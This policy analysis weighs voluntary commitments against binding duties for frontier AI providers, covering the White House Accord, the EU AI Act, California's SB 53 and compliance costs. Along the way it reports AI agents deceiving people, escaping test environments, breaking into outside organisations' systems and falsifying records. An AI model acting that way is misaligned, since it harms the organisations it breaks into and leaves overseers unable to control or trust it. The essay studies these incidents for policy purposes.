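In September 2026, OpenAI gave up an advantage for the sake of safety, which the payoff table predicts a company will not do. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI found this in its own tests, and no official had ordered it to withhold the model.

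OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales might have released it with a warning. The case is good evidence that a provider's own testing can stop a release, and it counts against the claim that companies never put safety first.

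It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it had a new flagship to sell in the meantime. A model that deceives its users and ignores its instructions is also a worse product, and OpenAI would have borne much of the damage itself. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and another accident would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. The company also had legal duties under California and EU rules that were already in force. People outside OpenAI can't easily tell how much each of these factors mattered.

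The public also learned of the decision only because the Wall Street Journal reported it. OpenAI then confirmed the report. If another company had gotten the same test results and released its model anyway, there might have been no story. One shelved model therefore cannot show how often companies make the opposite choice.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen to rely on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

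- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The president called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but the Accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

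The Accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is softer, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

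This is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check them. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, so this commitment is far more definite than a promise to empower safety teams. The signatories are also among the better performers. Five of the six made the 2023 commitments and averaged 71 percent on the scores above.

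The Accord falls short on public checking because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Illinois, by contrast, will make large developers publish redacted audit reports from 2028. A company that signed the Accord could receive a damning audit in 2027, change nothing, and face no penalty. Its directors would know, and some might resign or object, but customers and regulators might hear nothing about it.

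The Accord also binds only its signatories. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not among the six, and neither is any Chinese provider. In the two-firm example, if only A makes the promise, B earns the larger profit.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

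They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that its predictions of the next word are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is convenient, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The same model can do much more harm once a company gives it tools and internet access, without any change in its perplexity.

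OpenAI's argument for shared rules is nearly the same as the payoff table's: without them, cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI cites its own experience. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin). The argument applies equally to companies that are behind, so suspecting a leading company of wanting to slow its rivals does not refute it. That suspicion is still a reason to look hard at where the limits would fall.

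The proposal does not yet specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. Without checks and a penalty, a company would still gain from secretly exceeding the limit, and the others would have reason to suspect it of doing so. The companies could set up a private body to inspect its members and expel those that cheat. Expulsion would hurt a provider whose customers insisted on membership, but it would not affect one that had never joined. A law can bind that provider too, at least if it operates or sells its models where the law applies.

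## Have the duties already in force changed what providers do?

A law can bind a provider that would never join an industry agreement, but it does little good if the provider behaves as it would have anyway. Preventing harm justifies a duty only if the duty reduces harm, and there is little evidence so far on whether the duties already in force do.

The EU's and California's duties did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from breaking into other organisations' computers, although the duties were already in force. This counts against the duties, but less than it seems to, because the European Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026 and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties covered the tests in which the break-ins happened.

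### The EU's first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, whose firm represents some providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office supervised providers cooperatively before August. The office now has three powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes in order of severity. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can make the provider fix the problem or, at the extreme, take the model off the market. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking the case further.

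The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

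On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Virkkunen, quoted indirectly in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. These may have been a second round of requests, but the description could also fit the August ones.

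Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced a finding or a fine against either company.

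The AI Office's requests for information are probably the clearest effect of the EU's duties so far. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided what METR could examine. The AI Office, by contrast, chooses its own questions and can fine a company that ignores them or gives misleading answers. It will learn things that companies might not have volunteered, although this does not yet make any model safer.

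Four months is also normal for a case like this. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which began imposing its main duties on them in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Even so, Christoph thinks platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

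Incident reporting has worked less well. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their agents' unauthorised activity. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, because the duty depends on how one reads a single definition. A company that is unsure whether it must report has an obvious incentive to decide that it doesn't have to.

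### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act's duties apply to a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, as did Anthropic's, so the companies can argue that they had no duties under the Act at the time.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view. He told Euronews, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays, that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he doesn't think an escape counts as a company putting an agent into service. This fits the ordinary meaning of "putting into service", since companies do that on purpose.

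An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the other reading, that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The official thinks one happened at Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and Euronews noted that the incident also affected customers in the EU.

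That comparison is a good reason to want such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. A laboratory that accidentally releases a virus may have broken safety rules that applied inside the building. The AI Act instead exempts what happens inside the lab, and it is hard to find a clause that ends the exemption when something gets out.

The European Commission has better arguments than claiming that an escape is a kind of release. It says the Act requires providers to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the EU market. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Once the model went on sale, the Commission could ask whether the provider had assessed it properly and use the escape as evidence that it had not. This would not work for a model that never reached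 the EU market.

Some of the models may also have been on sale already. OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That wording implies GPT-5.6 Sol had been released. If it was on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release should not cover it. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested was legally a different model because it lacked the safeguards of the version it sold.

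Companies also use models for their own work, sometimes before releasing them. OpenAI staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that much internal use counts as placing a model on the market, because the company has built the model into a system and put that system into service. Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides and considers the question open.

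This reading fits the Medicare breach much better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing research for OpenAI rather than taking a test. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, and the victim was in Australia, so the Commission would need to show that OpenAI also used the agent in the EU.

If Scannell is right, the Act does not directly bind a company when its model is often most dangerous, with its safeguards switched off and its abilities still unknown. A company could also postpone its duties by keeping a powerful model to itself for longer.

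California's SB 53 also covers internal use, so it avoids this problem, at least on paper. Developers confidentially submit summaries of internal risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. CSIS finds that the New York and Illinois laws have a similar structure. However, the duty covers only catastrophic risk, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries from before July mentioned the possibility of an escape.

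### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's optional Code of Practice. Meta is the most prominent provider that has not. Christoph explains that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while providers that refuse can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Meta still has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

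The signatories publish a good deal about their models. Pistillo cites long reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on models they released in 2026, and Google's report on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro against its own safety framework. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and all three companies have tested for it. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely.

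The Code probably didn't cause much of this. OpenAI published a similar report on GPT-4 in 2023, two years before the EU's duties applied. Meta published the second version of its own safety framework in 2026 without signing the Code, although California law may have given it a reason to. CSIS found that the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. A law like that can stop companies from abandoning a practice, but it is unlikely to change their behaviour much at first.

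The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Only three of the four have signed the Code, so signing made no visible difference.

SB 53 might have encouraged the retreat. Once a company's safety framework is legally binding, a promise to pause becomes a legal risk, which the company can reduce by deleting the promise. The index does not show that this happened, and competition could explain the change equally well. But the possibility is a serious problem for any law that lets companies write their own duties.

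### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few months after SB 53 took effect. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

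Snow's answer may have been right, but it is open to question. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion concerns deception by a model in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Snow also could not have taken into account METR's finding that some agents had falsified records, which might make the attack reportable, because it came out later in August.

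It is hard to find out what companies have filed under SB 53. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the state may redact them even for legislators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her committee is supposed to oversee this area of law, so her uncertainty is evidence that the system is not informing the people who need to know.

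Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law secures only "disclosure of intent" and that what matters is whether companies have working safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim announced it, which is roughly what these critics would have expected.

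Supporters regard the law as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to produce evidence that later laws will need. These defences of the design are reasonable, but a law can hold a company to its commitments only if somebody checks them, and it can produce evidence only if the reporting threshold is low enough to catch what happens. The Carnegie report itself says California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

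Much of the legal pressure on OpenAI has come from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued the company under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general opened his own investigation before the state sued OpenAI in November.

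Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in making this claim, which nobody can now test. An annual audit might have found that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but the auditors would not have been present on 27 June, when staff decided that an alert did not require them to stop the evaluation.

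On 22 August, OpenAI asked California's legislators to make SB 53 stricter by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Goryachev. This is a real change of position, since the company had opposed SB 1047. But OpenAI gave its own accident as the reason, so the change should be attributed to the accident rather than the law. The company would also benefit if its rivals had to pay for precautions that it now has to take anyway.

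### Who checks the answers

A regulator learns little from the test results it demands if nobody on its staff can tell a good test from a bad one. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

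It is hard to say how many staff would be enough. Christoph cites a Pour Demain study that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, although other staff also work on these models. Meanwhile, the EU has given the office more to do, including supervising many products whose makers also built the underlying model.

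The office can get outside help. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and opened confidential channels for companies' staff and downstream developers to report violations. It also plans to help set up an EU capacity for evaluating models, which suggests that the present capacity is too small. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so regulators may have to compete for the same people.

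Public agencies also compete with the companies for people who understand AI models. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The first move helps California, because an office that deals with all kinds of emergencies needs that expertise. The shortage of experts is a reason to write duties that a small staff can enforce. An official can check in an afternoon whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the framework works could take months.

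### Paperwork and risk

The duties have clearly produced some paperwork. Companies have answered the AI Office's questions, and California has a system for receiving reports. It is much less clear that the duties have made an accident less likely. On 9 October 2026, 14 months after the EU's duties began to apply, the expert panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control. According to Euronews, its members warned Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but the experts have less reason than the companies to present the industry favorably.

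Different evidence would show that a duty had reduced risk:

| Duty | Change in paperwork | Evidence of lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company publishes one | Internal records show that it delayed a release or stopped a test because of the framework |
| Report incidents | The regulator receives reports | Other providers fix the same weakness after a warning |
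| Test the model | The company hands over results | The company fixes what it found, and outside testers can no longer reproduce the fault |
| Secure the model | The company writes a security policy | Testers hired to break in succeed less often with the same time and budget |

Counting accidents would not be enough to show whether the duties have changed what providers do. Suppose agents cause three serious break-ins in an average year, and a new law has no effect at all. Even if the break-ins are independent of one another, about one year in five will have at most one by chance, so a low count in a single year would not show that the law had worked. Reports could also rise because the law was working, if companies had started to find and report incidents that they used to miss.

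A better measure would be how often agents misbehave across many similar runs, with outsiders counting the same way before and after a duty begins. Even then, any improvement could have other causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that escapes from test environments fell by 75 percent after a law required companies to prevent them. If similar misbehaviour that no law covered fell by 60 percent over the same period, most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as better training methods or embarrassment over the Hugging Face attack. The law might account for the remaining 15 percentage points.

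Comparing companies that have duties with companies that do not would be harder, because nearly all the leading American providers operate in California. The staggered start dates may help a little, since Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028. Researchers could measure the same companies' safeguards in 2027 and again after the first audits, if the companies let them.

The delay before a victim learns of a break-in would be easier to measure. A shorter delay than Australia's Medicare agency had would reduce harm directly, because the victim could change its passwords and close the security gap sooner. But the reporting duties in the AI Act and the three state laws require providers to notify public authorities, not victims, so a provider could meet its reporting deadline while the victim still didn't know about the break-in.

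## Do binding duties hold back innovation, and is the cost worth it?

A duty that makes accidents less likely can still do more harm than it prevents. Industry groups made this argument against the California and New York laws. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, said that California's SB 53 "risks stifling frontier model development without adequately improving safety", according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it would harm innovation and competitiveness without making the public much safer.

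The claim that binding duties stifle innovation could mean several things. A duty can cost money, delay a release, expose trade secrets, conflict with another state's rules, protect large firms from smaller competitors, or help foreign rivals. These objections need separate answers, because a duty that takes little staff time could still be expensive if it delayed a release.

### What compliance costs a provider

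Lekas complained of "a new layer of operational burdens" but did not quantify them. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimates the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties on foundation models, which were the heaviest under negotiation at the time.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Extra internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total as a share of investment |
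|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

The figure for internal tests is based on five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, in addition to the testers a company already employs. Each tenfold increase in compute makes this work take a third longer. The figure for outside tests allows for a second evaluation if the model fails the first. Quality management means the written procedures a company uses to check its own compliance.

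These staffing assumptions are generous, but the estimate omits several costs. It covers the work of showing that a model complies, but not the cost of fixing the faults that testers find or of releasing the model late. It also omits incident reporting, which the final Act requires. The percentages also look too small because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for its next model. For a model the size of GPT-4, counting only a quarter of the hardware cost would raise compliance costs from 0.22 percent of the investment to about 0.7 percent.

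The Future Society calls its cost estimates "back-of-the-envelope" and used them to recommend stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low number. But even if compliance for the largest model cost ten times the estimate, it would come to about €14 million, still less than 1 percent of the investment.

Cost estimates also depend on what companies would have done anyway. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an early dispute about this. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included a quality management system in his estimate for the AI Act, which raised the total by hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because they thought most companies already had one. Either could be right for a particular company. But if a duty costs little because companies already comply, it will also change little, which is roughly the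 case with the American state laws.

For comparison, *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's statistical office that bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, so the estimate mostly concerns downstream developers. That expense would matter much more to the dozen people who make the discharge-letter program than a similar one would to their model provider.

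Reporting duties seem cheaper still, though the estimates are poor. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines a US Commerce Department rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have made developers of the most powerful models report every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called this estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year.

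Rinehart, who suspects that official figures are too low, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated that the first year of compliance would take 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. At $100.61 an hour, the wage he quotes for lawyers in California, even the highest estimate comes to about $115,000. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence of what a company would spend, and Rinehart offers them only as a "gut check". He also cites a 2018 review in which government auditors found one official paperwork estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. Nobody in this dispute named a sum that would stop a company from training a frontier model.

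### The same $5 million in two budgets

A cost that is trivial for OpenAI could be crushing for a start-up. Suppose a duty costs every provider $5 million a year, whatever its size:

| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of the duty | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of the budget | 25% | 0.25% |
| Left for everything else | $15 million | $1.995 billion |
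| Customers | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Cost per customer | $500 | $5 |

The small provider must either cut its research by at least a quarter or charge each customer $495 more than its rival does to cover the same duty. Investors who foresee this may never fund the company. The large provider might welcome the duty, because losing a competitor could be worth more to it than $5 million.

*California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes this objection, arguing that rules about paperwork stifle advances and "benefit firms with high-powered lobbyists". It offers no figures, and its author had ChatGPT write most of the first two paragraphs, including the complaint about SB 53's "heavy compliance burdens", which he then endorsed. Even so, the table shows that the mechanism it describes is real.

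The objection that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms applies less to frontier duties than to regulation in general. By The Future Society's figures, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP requires an investment of almost €2 billion, so a company with $20 million to spend could not build one. Exemptions for small firms can protect it from other duties. The harder case is a challenger with a budget of $200 million. A duty costing $5 million would take 2.5 percent of that budget, which probably would not put the company out of business but is ten times the leader's share.

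Another trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes nearly the opposite complaint. Its 2025 paper, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, objects that both states focus on large developers, although a small one can also build a risky model. That is a fair point about risk, but extending the duties to small developers would impose the burden that R Street fears.

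### Delay, secrets and rivals

A late release could cost much more than the paperwork. If a duty delayed a model that would earn $5 billion in its first year by a month, and the provider never recovered those sales, it would lose about $417 million. That is hundreds of times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for the largest model. The Future Society assumes such a model would need more than five months of extra internal testing, so the length of any delay depends largely on when the company does that work.

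A company can avoid most of the delay from required testing by testing earlier versions while training continues and letting outside testers work at the same time. The objection to this delay would be very strong if testing began only after training had finished. None of the four laws requires a company to wait for an official's approval. A delay that affects every provider also harms each one less than a delay that affects only one, because customers cannot switch to a rival that released earlier. The public still goes without the new model's improvements during the delay. NetChoice raised a similar concern when it told New York's governor that the RAISE Act would harm the development of solutions to pressing problems.

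Trade secrets are a bigger concern with audits than with public reports, because companies can redact them from the reports. CCIA objects to California's requirement that companies justify each redaction. Without it, a company could black out an embarrassing test result and call it a trade secret, so the extra work seems worthwhile.

Auditors, however, need access to information that companies keep from the public. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed mandatory audits in June 2026, NetChoice's Patrick Hedger said this "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, replied that doing without outside verifiers would be riskier. Neither gave evidence about how often auditors leak secrets. Illinois's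 rule that allows auditors to read some documents without taking notes would stop them from copying a file, but not from remembering an idea and later working for a rival. Confidentiality contracts help, as they do with financial auditors. For the most sensitive methods, an auditor could also check that a safeguard works without learning how the company trained the model.

R Street also objects to a "mish-mash" of state rules, and CCIA's comparison from October 2025 shows how much those rules could have differed. New York's bill had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times California's maximum, and up to $30 million for later ones. The two states also set different reporting deadlines and casualty thresholds for the harms they covered.

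New York has since brought most of its law into line with California's, though the deadlines still differ. A company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours, so in practice it follows the stricter one. Contradictory rules would be worse, such as one state requiring a company to publish something that another requires it to keep secret, but CCIA's comparison includes no such case. Even so, lawyers have to check each law's definitions whenever something goes wrong, and each new state law adds to that work.

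A single federal law would solve the problem of conflicting state laws, and R Street's article favours a federal approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and instead placed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that this would turn the present floor on state legislation into a ceiling. Conflicting state laws are a good argument for one national rule, but not for no rule, and much depends on whether the national rule would be as strong as the laws it replaced.

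The concern about foreign rivals is harder to assess. R Street argues that regulation gives an advantage to companies in less regulated places, and CCIA warns of measures that "propel innovation elsewhere". The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so a provider cannot escape it by moving its headquarters, and a Chinese provider that sells there has the same duties as an American one. But an American company that sells in the EU is at a disadvantage against rivals that stay out of regulated markets and compete with it elsewhere. Compliance costs below 1 percent of the investment would hardly decide the outcome, but repeated delays of several months could.

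### Anthropic's draft bill

Some providers want binding rules, which weakens the argument that such rules would ruin the industry. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic went further and wrote a federal bill, which it had been privately showing to lawmakers when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

The draft would require outside evaluators to check frontier developers' models and practices. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm as severe as the catastrophes in California's law. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would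 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Safety advocates quickly attacked Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. If so, the duty would cost less to meet but lose most of its value.

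Blocking a model under the draft would be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

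Hashim finds Anthropic's draft bill better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He also said the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

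The draft is good evidence that a leading provider can tolerate audits and reports, but poor evidence that it could tolerate every duty, since Anthropic accepted the less burdensome duties and made the most burdensome one, a blocked release, hard to impose. A company that cared only about profit would do the same, as would one that sincerely wanted regulation but distrusted the officials who would enforce it. Hashim thinks Anthropic's treatment by the Trump administration explains much of the draft. Whatever the motive, legislators should not treat a provider's support for a bill as proof that the bill is strong enough.

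### French firms with 49 employees

The best evidence of measured effects on innovation comes from older rules. France used to impose labour duties on any firm that reached 50 employees, including setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. Many firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined whether these firms also innovated less. They followed 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, starting with those that had between 10 and 100 employees, and counted their patents. Larger firms were more likely to have a patent, and the share with one rose steadily with size until it dropped just below 50 employees.

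Firms near the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the labour rules, so the three economists added a stronger test. They studied 20,640 manufacturing exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside the firms' control, such as rising Chinese demand for cars. This growth normally led to more patents, but the increase was much smaller among firms with 45 to 49 employees, presumably because expanding would have brought them under the rules.

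To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they fitted these results to a model in which firms grow by inventing better products. In that model, the rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduced innovation by 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss to people's welfare was equivalent to losing at least 2.2 percent of their consumption. The patent counts come directly from the data, but these estimates depend on the model being roughly right about firms far from the threshold.

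The loss was confined to incremental inventions. Heavily cited patents did not decline, perhaps because a firm with a really big idea expects to grow far beyond 50 employees anyway. This would be reassuring for frontier AI, where companies often multiply their training compute rather than slightly exceed a threshold. But Aghion and colleagues also mention a study of multinational firms in which job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Other studies found that job protection increased innovation. Because the findings conflict, it would be rash to rely on the reassuring one.

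The French study is most useful as a warning about thresholds, since a duty that begins at a set size can discourage firms from reaching it even if the duty itself is reasonable. The 5.7 percent figure applies poorly to foundation models because French employers paid for their works councils every year in proportion to their payroll, while much of the cost of complying with a foundation model law is fixed and small compared with the investment. The study also doesn't measure the benefits of the rules. In an earlier summary, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021), Aghion and colleagues warn against concluding that regulation is all bad, since society might value job security enough to make up for the loss.

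### Apps after the GDPR

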